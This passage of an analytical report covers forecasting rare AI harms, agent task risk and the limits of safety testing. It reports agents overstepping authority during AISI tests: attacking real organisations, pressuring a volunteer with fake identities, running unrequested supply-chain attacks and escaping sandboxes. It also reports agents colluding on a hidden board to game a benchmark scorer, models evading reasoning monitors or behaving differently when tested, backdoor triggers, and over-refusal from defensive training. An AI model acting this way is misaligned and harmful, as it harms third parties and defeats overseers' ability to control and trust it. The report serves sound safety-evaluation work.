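2. Convert each risk to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). This stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so that a risk of 1 in a million becomes −2.6, a risk of 1 in 100 becomes −1.5 and a risk of 90% becomes 2.3.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all queries that score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest.
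4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, with constants a and b:

$$\log S = a\psi + b$$

5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score that only one query in n exceeds, by setting S to 1/n:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

6. Convert this score back to a probability, exp(−exp(−ψ<sub>n</sub>)), which is the forecast of the worst-query risk.

(The paper prints the formula in step 5 with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the line in step 4.)

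Suppose the line from a test of 1,000 queries puts the 1-in-100 query at a risk of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the 1-in-1,000 query at 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line in these scores means that it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in queries:

| Queries | Worst-query risk on the line |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>−4</sup> |
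| 10,000 | 10<sup>−2.67</sup>, or 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 10<sup>−1.78</sup>, or 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10<sup>−1.19</sup>, or 6.5% |

The test would probably have produced no harmful answers, but the forecast is that a deployment of a million queries will include a query that gets a harmful answer about 1 in every 15 times it is asked.

Jones and colleagues forecast aggregate risk by simulating a deployment. They draw a risk at random for each query, using the test results for ordinary queries and the line for queries rarer than any in the test. They then apply the product formula.

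### Why the line should be straight

Extreme value theory is the statistics of the highest or lowest of many random values. Suppose a tester scores 10,000 queries and splits them into ten batches of 1,000. The highest score overall is the highest of the ten batch maxima. If the distribution of the maximum settles into a fixed shape as batches grow, merging batches can only shift or stretch that shape. Only three families of distributions have this property.

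In one of them, the Gumbel family, merging batches shifts the distribution without stretching it. Every tenfold increase in queries raises the highest score by the same amount, which is why the line is straight. In the second family, the increases keep growing, so a straight line would eventually be too low. In the third, they shrink as the highest score approaches a ceiling, so a straight line would eventually be too high.

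The theory doesn't determine which family a language model's scores belong to. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of the computation used rises. Keeping the riskiest of a growing number of queries is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern. The analogy makes the line plausible but doesn't prove it. The theory also applies only to the far end of the distribution, and the ten highest scores in a test of 100 queries may not be far enough out.

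### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using a model without refusal training to write 100,000 queries about each. They measured how likely two Claude models and their base versions (the same models before safety training) were to answer with a particular harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

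The method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, was compared with a log-normal approach, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Forecasts of worst-query risk | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The typical error fell with larger tests, from a factor of about 100 with 100 queries to about 22 with 1,000. The line was within one power of ten of the true risk 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a success rate of 86%, but this applies to forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

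The line was more accurate on the other measures too. For aggregate risk in deployments of up to 500,000 queries, its average error was 1.3 powers of ten, against 2.5 for the log-normal fit. When Jones and colleagues forecast how many queries would exceed a fixed level of risk, the line's average error was about 0.8 powers of ten and the log-normal fit's was about 3.7, because a curve that is slightly too low can make the most dangerous queries look thousands of times rarer than they are.

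The probability of one particular sentence is easy to compute, but it's a poor measure of harm, since the model could give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a key ingredient or technique anywhere in the answer. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest risk in the test would also be the highest in deployment. These risks were much larger to begin with, so there was less room for error. When a deployment query had a risk above 50% but no test query did, the forecast was also above 50% three times out of four.

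### Power-seeking and automated testing

The method also applies to harm that no user intends. Businesses give the same model different standing instructions, and some of these might make it more inclined to seek power. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer 107 two-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. In one question, the choice was between helping a government agency analyse existing policies and helping it create new ones.

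Here the risk was the probability of choosing the misaligned option. The line's forecast of the highest risk was off by 5 percentage points on average, and the log-normal forecast by 12. The line's advantage was smaller when no instruction in the test had made the misaligned option the more likely choice, with average errors of 14 and 18 points. This is when a developer most needs a forecast. When the researchers combined ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well. A model's preference on a two-choice question may also be a poor predictor of what it does when it can act.

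The last experiment used the forecasts to plan automated testing. A tester with a fixed budget wanted to find the single most effective attack query, and could have a cheap model write many queries or an expensive model write fewer. The forecasts identified the better choice in 63% of 223 comparisons, while always choosing the model that won more often would have been right in 54%. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

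### Forecasting without a curve

Angell and colleagues make a forecast for unseen queries that doesn't assume any particular shape. Let F(τ) be the share of test queries whose risk is at most τ. If n new queries are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that at least one has a risk above τ is

$$\Pr\left[\max_i Q(c_i) > \tau\right] = 1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 2% of the test queries have a risk above 10%, the chance of meeting at least one such query among 100 new ones is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 87%.

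The researchers tried this on the 7,725 paraphrases they had made of 309 harmful requests. They estimated the risk of each by importance sampling instead of relying on the probability of a single sentence. They used a random 30% of the paraphrases as the test and the other 70% as the deployment. The forecasts were close to the observed results at different levels of τ.

This task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set, whereas they forecast for sets up to 900 times as large. The 25 paraphrases of each request were split at random, so almost every request must have appeared in both sets, and the experiment tested new wordings rather than new subjects. Also, if no test query has a risk above τ, F(τ) is 1 and the formula's forecast is zero, however large n is. Jones and colleagues' line can forecast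 risks above the highest in the test because it assumes a shape for the unobserved part of the distribution. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by using their own, better risk estimates to fit the line.

### When the test lacks a rare kind of query

Both forecasts require test and deployment queries to come from the same distribution, and a mismatch can make any test misleading. Even without a mismatch, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 20,000 uses a very effective trick. A test of 1,000 queries has a 5% chance of including one, while a deployment of 90,000 has a 99% chance. If the test misses the trick, the line describes only the ordinary queries, and the forecast will probably be too low.

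Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the line's forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven open models they tested. They used prompts marked as toxic in the moderation data of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured risk as the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, so it is hard to know how far the result extends to serious harm.

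In their analysis, random variation between tests usually makes the forecast too high when the line has only ten points, which may be why only a third of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. A missing kind of query makes the forecast too low, and a tail that isn't straight can make it too high or too low. A larger test doesn't guarantee a better forecast. When Schwarzer and Niekum tried different test sizes on a similar offensive-word score, the forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000.

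One proposal is to train the model so that its highest risks fall on a straight line. In a game where users try to extract a secret password from a small model, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The first attempts on the toxic prompts ruined the models, which then answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept the models working and reduced the error by a factor of about 3. The training requires risk scores for a deployment-sized set of queries, so it is mainly useful to a developer who will need many later forecasts from small tests.

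As another partial remedy, Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast continually with real queries after release. This would reduce the mismatch, but a rare kind of query would enter the calculation only after someone had sent it.

### When users adapt

These experiments fix the deployment queries in advance, but real attackers can learn from a near miss, rephrase it and share what works. In the earlier forecast for 100,000 queries, the worst query has a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer. If one user sends it once, it adds 0.017 to the expected number of harmful answers. If an attacker notices it and sends it 100 times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 81%.

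Copying also breaks the independence between queries. Suppose 10,000 users each choose one of 100 prompts from a website. In Angell and colleagues' formula, n should be 100, not 10,000, because the website has only 100 separate chances to include a dangerous prompt. If 2% of prompts are dangerous, the chance that the website lists at least one is 87% instead of almost 100%. But each dangerous prompt on the list will reach the system about 100 times.

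### Shared flaws

Even if users act separately, their queries go to the same model, with the same instructions and tools. The formula for aggregate risk would still be correct if the developer knew each query's risk exactly and the system generated each answer independently. But one unknown flaw can raise the risk of many queries together. For example, if the drug handbook that the medical assistant consults has a wrong entry, every nurse who asks about that drug could get the same wrong dose.

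Each of the following hypothetical deployments handles a million queries, and the expected number of harmful answers in each is 1. In the second and third, the system gives harmful answers only if it has the flaw.

| Source of the risk | Expected harmful answers | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared flaw, every query has a risk of 1 in a million | 1 | 63% | About 1 in 9 million |
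| 10% chance of a flaw that gives every query a risk of 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 1% chance of a flaw that gives every query a risk of 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1% | 1% |

The shared flaw makes it less likely that anything goes wrong, but when something does, it tends to happen many times. In the last row, a flawed system would give about 100 harmful answers. A developer who assumed independence would overestimate the chance of at least one failure by a factor of 63 and underestimate the chance of ten or more by a factor of about 90,000. The overestimate matters more for a harm that is catastrophic even once, while the underestimate matters more when people can cope with isolated failures but not with many at once, as when a hospital has enough antidote for two overdoses.

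The expected count is the same in every row because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. The chance of at least one harmful answer never exceeds the expected count, so a developer who can show that the expected count is below 0.01 can claim an aggregate risk below 1% without assuming independence. But the expected count has to include the chance that the system has a flaw nobody has found.

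Testing is better at finding a shared flaw than at finding scattered failures. In the last row, 10,000 test queries would have a 63% chance of exposing the flaw if it were there. If all the answers were harmless, the chance that the system was flawed would fall from 1% to 0.37%, and so would the chance of any harm in deployment. In the first row, the same 10,000 harmless answers would leave the risk unchanged. Testing has this advantage only if the flaw also affects the test queries. If the incorrect handbook entry concerns a drug that no test query mentions, even a very large test won't reveal it.

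## Estimating the risk of a task carried out by an agent

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools to search files, run code, send messages or move money. Its actions can do harm even when nothing it writes is harmful, so the judge has to assess actions as well as answers. The quantity to estimate is task risk, the probability that one complete run of a task contains a harmful event.

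### When an action counts as harmful

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that methods for judging text don't carry over to actions. In their example, an agent that can delete user accounts reads a document containing an instruction to delete user 7731 as part of a supposed quality test. The delete command is harmless as text. Whether it does damage depends on facts that aren't in the command: whether the user gave the agent authority to delete accounts, and whether the instruction came from the user.

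The usual safety score records whether a model refused malicious requests and complied with benign ones. Li and Zhao would replace it with three separate measures. If auth(a) is the authority that action a uses and A is the authority the user granted, the measures are:

- *Competence*: the action accomplishes what the user intended.
- *Restraint*: the action stays within the granted authority, so auth(a) ⊆ A.
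- *Resistance*: the action doesn't obey a malicious request or an instruction that an outsider planted in something the agent read.

Suppose the hospital gives its medical assistant tools for changing prescriptions and ordering stock, and a nurse asks it to cancel a duplicate prescription.

| What the agent does | Competence | Restraint | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels it with a tool that can change only this patient's record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
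| Cancels it with administrator access to every record on the ward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refuses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cancels it, then places a permitted stock order because a supplier's email told it to | Yes | Yes | No |

A refuse-or-comply score is the same for the agent that used administrator access and the one that used the narrow tool, because both complied with a harmless request. An agent that refuses the request, like the useless system described earlier, fails only on competence.

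Li and Zhao base their case on three earlier studies. In one, models used no more authority than they needed throughout the task on fewer than 15% of requests, although nobody was attacking them. Li and Zhao blame the design of the tools. Narrow tools require details such as a folder name, while broad tools require few details and are easier to use. Another study found that training agents to resist planted instructions could backfire. The trained agents failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. One trained agent also carried out 78% of attacks like the account deletion, because the requests lacked the wording it had learned to associate with attacks.

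Li and Zhao conclude that training can't make actions safe, and that a separate program should compare each action with the user's grant, then allow it, narrow it or refer it to a person. This is good advice, but they overstate the case for it. A user can write the limits of an agent's authority into the prompt, and some models overstep much more often than others in the same test. Someone also has to specify A for the separate program, which Li and Zhao list as an open problem for open-ended tasks. They also treat harmful text as equally harmful whoever asked for it, which Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example contradicts.

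An agent that stays within its permissions can still cause harm. For example, one allowed to change doses can enter a dose ten times too high. The judge of task risk therefore has to count damaging mistakes within the agent's permissions as well as actions that exceed them.

### From the risk of a step to the risk of a task

The hazard rate h is the probability that a step causes a harmful event, given that none has happened yet. If h is the same at every step, the agent gets through k steps without a harmful event with probability (1 − h)<sup>k</sup>, so the task risk is

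$$R_{\text{task}} = 1 - (1-h)^k$$

At a hazard rate of 0.0001 per step, the risk is about 2% for a task of 200 steps, 18% for 2,000 steps, and 86% for 20,000 steps. An agent that seems very reliable at each step can therefore be unfit for long tasks.

To keep the risk of a 2,000-step task below 1%, the hazard rate has to be below about 5 in a million per step. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need 600,000 steps without a harmful event to show this, which is 300 full runs. Runs of 200 steps are easier to set up, and 3,000 of them also add up to 600,000 steps, but they can replace the full runs only if late steps are no more dangerous than early ones.

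### Why the hazard rate changes during a run

If the hazard rate varies, each step needs its own value, just as each query did in the formula for aggregate risk. One reason it varies is that errors cascade. In the experiments that Li and Zhao cite, an agent would wrongly refuse a harmless step, the surrounding software would retry, and the same text would trigger the same refusal until the run timed out. Timeouts rose from 13% to as much as 99%. Those runs were useless rather than harmful, but a harmful error can spread in the same way. If the hospital agent saves the wrong patient number at step 20, every later step that uses the number is wrong.

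Obstacles also raise the hazard rate, because a blocked agent looks for a way around them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks lead agents to more transgressive solutions. AISI's *Incident Report* adds that the difficulty of the task is only part of the explanation, since some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

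Checks can reduce the risk of a task. A supervisor or monitoring program can end a run before the agent does any damage, and a spending limit ends it whether or not anything is wrong. Testers have to watch for such limits in their own set-ups, because a cap on computing power removes the late steps from the risk estimate. AISI has found that the usual caps also change how capable an agent appears.

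Suppose a task takes 2,000 steps, with a hazard rate of 1 in 100,000 per step. In one run out of ten, the agent hits an obstacle halfway through, and its hazard rate rises to about 1 in 1,000 per step for the rest of the run. The risk is 2% for a smooth run and 64% for a blocked one, or about 8% on average. A tester who stopped every run at 200 steps would never see the obstacle. They would measure a risk of 0.2% and, assuming a constant hazard rate, forecast 2% for the full task. A monitor that ended blocked runs 50 steps after the obstacle would reduce the average risk from 8% to 2.4%.

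### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on two simulated computer networks. Each agent had to break into a network and find a protected piece of data. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. It then found that agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

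Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6% by Clopper and Pearson's method. Both of Sol's actions occurred in one run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
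| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the runs as independent. One agent left accounts and files on the internet with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used them.

The test conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but it didn't cover what they were allowed to do on the open internet. In Li and Zhao's terms, AISI had specified only part of A.

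The software developer Simon Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under such conditions. Those conditions explain how the agents could reach real people. But agents in the other 112 runs took no such action, and Mythos 5 overstepped far more often than the rest, so the model mattered too. The table can't show whether the five other models were more restrained or just less able.

### What to divide by

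Several figures can accurately describe the same 19 unsanctioned actions. There were 0.16 per run overall and 0.40 per run of Mythos 5. As with queries, it makes sense to count actions if the damage adds up, and affected runs if one overstep is already too many. Neither count gives the number of independent failures, because AISI traced most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

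Exposure also varies with the length of a run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated network every time they completed a run. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. If both had a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 per hour, the risk of a median run would be 1.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. If they instead had the same risk per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's hourly hazard rate would be nearly three times GPT-6 Astra's.

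The right figure depends on what is fixed in the deployment. A company with 500 jobs to finish should look at the risk per finished job, while one that runs ten agents day and night should look at the risk per hour. The risk per finished job also includes the risk from failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the well-defended network, so any harm it did there would have come without a finished job.

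A very large denominator can make a risk look negligible. After its models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe, a rate of about 1 in 2.3 million transcripts. But all four occurred in tests built by one outside partner, where Claude was mistakenly connected to the open internet after being told that it had no access. The number of runs with that fault would be a much better denominator for estimating the risk when a test environment is connected to the internet by mistake.

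The type of task can reverse the ranking of two models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports on an AISI simulation of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. AISI hadn't asked for an attack, but GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

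Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in browsing and office work. Both sets of results can be right, because the tests used different tasks and counted different events. A buyer should ask for results on tasks like their own.

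A rate of zero also deserves some suspicion when the developer already knew about the failure. Transformer describes an OpenAI test that tempted Astra to cheat on hard problems, much as in the Hugging Face incident described below. Astra's rate of cheating was 0.0%. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated that incident, did not find such sudden drops encouraging. A developer can train away a known misbehaviour without changing its cause, and AISI's simulation suggests that Astra still oversteps in other ways.

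### Rates with the safeguards off

AISI ran the simulation with Astra's cyber classifiers switched off, so 29.2% isn't the rate for the product that customers use. OpenAI combines refusal training with classifiers and later detection of abuse. To get from one rate to the other, a developer would need to know, for each type of task j, its share of real use w<sub>j</sub>, its risk without safeguards r<sub>j</sub>, and the share of harmful runs that the safeguards stop, b<sub>j</sub>:

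$$R_{\text{product}} = \sum_j w_j\, r_j\,(1-b_j)$$

If 1 real task in 10,000 resembled AISI's and the safeguards stopped 90% of the attacks, this type of task would add about 3 attacks per million tasks. The 1 in 10,000 and the 90% are both invented, and the 90% is especially hard to guess because a classifier that recognises malicious code may let through a polite message from a fake account.

Other features of the simulation probably affected the rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor would presumably have said no. Astra still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to put only the listed, local parts of the environment in scope. Help Net Security reports that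 AISI's main reservation was that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. That could have pushed the rate up or down, so 29.2% isn't a safe upper limit either.

The rate with safeguards off applies directly to developers and testers who run models that way. AISI's July agents were running with safeguards off when they contacted real people.

### When runs are not independent

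On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant each to work alone. Many had received impossible tasks by accident and began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used one unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but thought it would help the group.

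The 700 attackers were 58% of the 1,200 agents on the board, but at most a few per cent of all those launched. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. The agents were reacting to one another, so they were not 1,200 independent trials. Treating them as independent would give the 58% a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which would be meaningless. Only one attack took place, and a repeat of the experiment might have produced none.

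Survey statisticians have a correction for correlated observations. If ρ measures how strongly the outcomes in a group go together, from 0 for independent agents to 1 for agents that all do the same thing, then n agents carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 1,200 agents, that is about 10 if ρ is 0.1 and about 2 if ρ is 0.5.

Agents that run on the same model tend to have the same weaknesses. If they can message each other, one agent's discoveries can also spread to the rest. One agent found a weakness at Hugging Face, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

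An invented example shows how much communication between agents can raise task risk. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to attack an outside company. If they can't communicate, the expected number of attackers is 1. Suppose instead that they share a message board, and 60% of the agents join in as soon as any agent finds a way. The chance that at least one will find a way is 63%, so the expected number of attackers is about 380. The average task risk has risen from 0.1% to 38%, although each agent is no better at finding a way in on its own.

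Testing agents one at a time would reveal only the 0.1%. To estimate the risk of the deployment, a tester has to run the agents in realistic numbers, with whatever channels they could find in deployment, and count each group as one trial. By the 3/n rule, showing that the chance of a group attack is below 1% would take about 300 groups without an attack, or 300,000 runs at 1,000 agents per group.

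## Why a test result may fail to hold in deployment

A risk estimate applies to the conditions of the test that produced it. In real use, the system may receive a different mix of queries, and users may try harder than the testers did to get a harmful answer. The model may also have behaved well in the test only because it detected that it was being tested. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve any of these problems.

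### Different queries and more persistent users

Suppose 5% of the questions in the hospital's test concern newborns. The medical assistant gives harmful answers to 2 in 1,000 questions about adults and 8 in 1,000 about newborns, or 2.3 in 1,000 overall. The pharmacist misses 5% of the harmful answers, so there are 1.15 harmful doses per 10,000 answers, which is below the limit of 2. The hospital then installs the assistant on a maternity ward, where half the questions concern newborns. The rate rises to 2.5 per 10,000, which is above the limit, although the assistant answers each kind of question as well as before.

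A tester who knows the new mix can correct for it by weighting the rate of harmful answers for each kind of question by that kind's share of real use. But the test has to include enough questions of each kind. In a test of 1,000 questions, only 50 would concern newborns, and there is a 67% chance that none of those 50 answers would be harmful.

Even with the right mix, testers can underestimate the risk by giving up too soon, since real users can repeat a request until it succeeds or build up to it gradually. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports on a November 2026 Anthropic paper, which argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

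In Anthropic's two kinds of test, Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than Claude Opus 5 in different areas. On single requests, it gave slightly fewer harmless answers, mainly when users asked about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

Testers can also try harder than most users. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra production safeguards, and it used a version with reduced safety training to see how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. Such tests can overstate the risk from ordinary customers, but they help estimate what a determined attacker could achieve.

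### A trigger that tests almost never hit

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint, calculates how wrong a test can be when something that triggers harmful behaviour is rare in tests but common in use. One example is a self-driving car that engineers test on data with hardly any snow, and that someone then drives in a snowy region. The calculation uses three quantities:

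- ε is the trigger's frequency in tests, or an upper limit on it.
- δ is its frequency in real use, or a lower limit on it.
- L is the loss gap, the difference in average loss between queries with the trigger and queries without it. If a harmful answer counts as a loss of 1 and a harmless one as 0, L is the difference in the probability of harm.

The tester draws m queries at random from the test distribution, sees only the model's outputs, and estimates the risk in real use. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

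$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The proof compares two models. One is safe, and the other behaves identically unless the trigger is present, in which case it does harm.

1. The chance that none of the m test queries contains the trigger is at least (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>.
2. If none does, the two models give the same outputs, so the tester can't tell them apart and has to report the same estimate for both.
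3. The real risks of the two models differ by at least δL. Wherever the estimate falls, it is off by at least δL/2 for one of them.
4. If the tester is equally likely to have either model, the chance of being that far off is at least half of (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>. Multiplying this by δL/2 gives the bound.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 tests, the trigger appears in 1 test query in 10,000 and in half of real queries, and L is 1. There is a 90.5% chance that the test never includes the trigger. The expected error for the worse of the two models is at least 0.5/4 × 0.905, or about 0.11. (Step 4 ignores any error smaller than δL/2. Whenever the outputs are the same, the errors for the two models add up to at least δL, so a stricter count would double the bound to about 0.23.)

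A tester who takes a clean record at face value can report almost no risk for a model that does harm in half of its answers in deployment. The 3/n rule still holds for the test distribution. After 1,000 harmless answers, it puts the risk there below 0.3%, and the model's actual risk on test queries, ε, is only 0.01%. Finding the trigger for the harmful behavior with 95% probability takes about 3/ε random tests, or 30,000 in this example.

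Adaptive testers choose each query in the light of earlier answers. The bound for them is much weaker:

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

In the example, this bound is about 0.00002, some 5,000 times smaller than the bound for random tests. Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs so that no search strategy finds them more often than chance. But real queries then hit them just as rarely, so the tester can miss only a small risk.

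Srivastava uses cryptography to design a trigger that real queries often contain but adaptive testers can't find. Only someone with a secret key can construct this trigger, so the model could do harm on every real query while no feasible search would reveal it. This describes a backdoor planted in a model well, but ordinary users don't send queries built with secret keys.

Access to the model's internals seems to offer a way out. Suppose a probe reads the activations and reports whether the trigger is active. According to the preprint, a tester who corrects for the probe's errors can estimate the risk to within e, with probability 1 − η, from

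$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2 e^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples of test queries and as many of real ones. Here γ is the probe's sensitivity plus its specificity (the share of trigger-free queries it classifies correctly), minus 1. The trigger's frequency in tests doesn't appear in the formula. With a perfect probe, getting within 0.05 with 95% probability takes about 39,500 samples of each kind.

However, the tester usually has no real queries before release. A tester who did could get the same accuracy without a probe by running the model on about 740 of them and judging the answers. The proof also doesn't seem to account for how rare the trigger is in tests. In the example, 39,500 test queries would contain it about four times, too few to measure how harmful the triggered answers are.

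Srivastava constructs worst cases and acknowledges that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. The theorem means random testing alone can't guarantee safety in real use, but it gives no reason to suspect that any particular model has such triggers.

### How often models recognise a test

A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell when it is being tested, could behave well in tests and badly when it sees no sign of a test.

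Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave separate copies of the model complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also searched it for metagaming, their term for reasoning about how the model's overseers would judge it.

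| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

If a model misbehaved exactly when this detector classified a transcript as real, ε would be about 0.0001 for the scheming tests and δ about 0.95. The worked example therefore assumes a plausible ability to tell tests from real use. But there is no evidence that GPT-5.2 behaves this way. The first column also shows only what the model can recognise when asked directly, which may be more than it notices while working. The detector seemed to rely largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or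 a request for a file called solution.py.

Models seem to be mentioning tests more often. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, reported that signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the models of late 2026. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scored each for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

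A score of 6 is supposed to mean that the model's awareness that it might be in a test affected a concrete choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. An agent that suspects a test might take more care, or it might take less because it thinks nothing is at stake.

Good results are harder to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable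 5.2, also more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The drop from 39% to 3.1% could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, a finding quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests, the newer model was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning, so its written reasoning may reveal less about whether it has recognised a test. When OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to expand on the limits of its alignment tests, it warned that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

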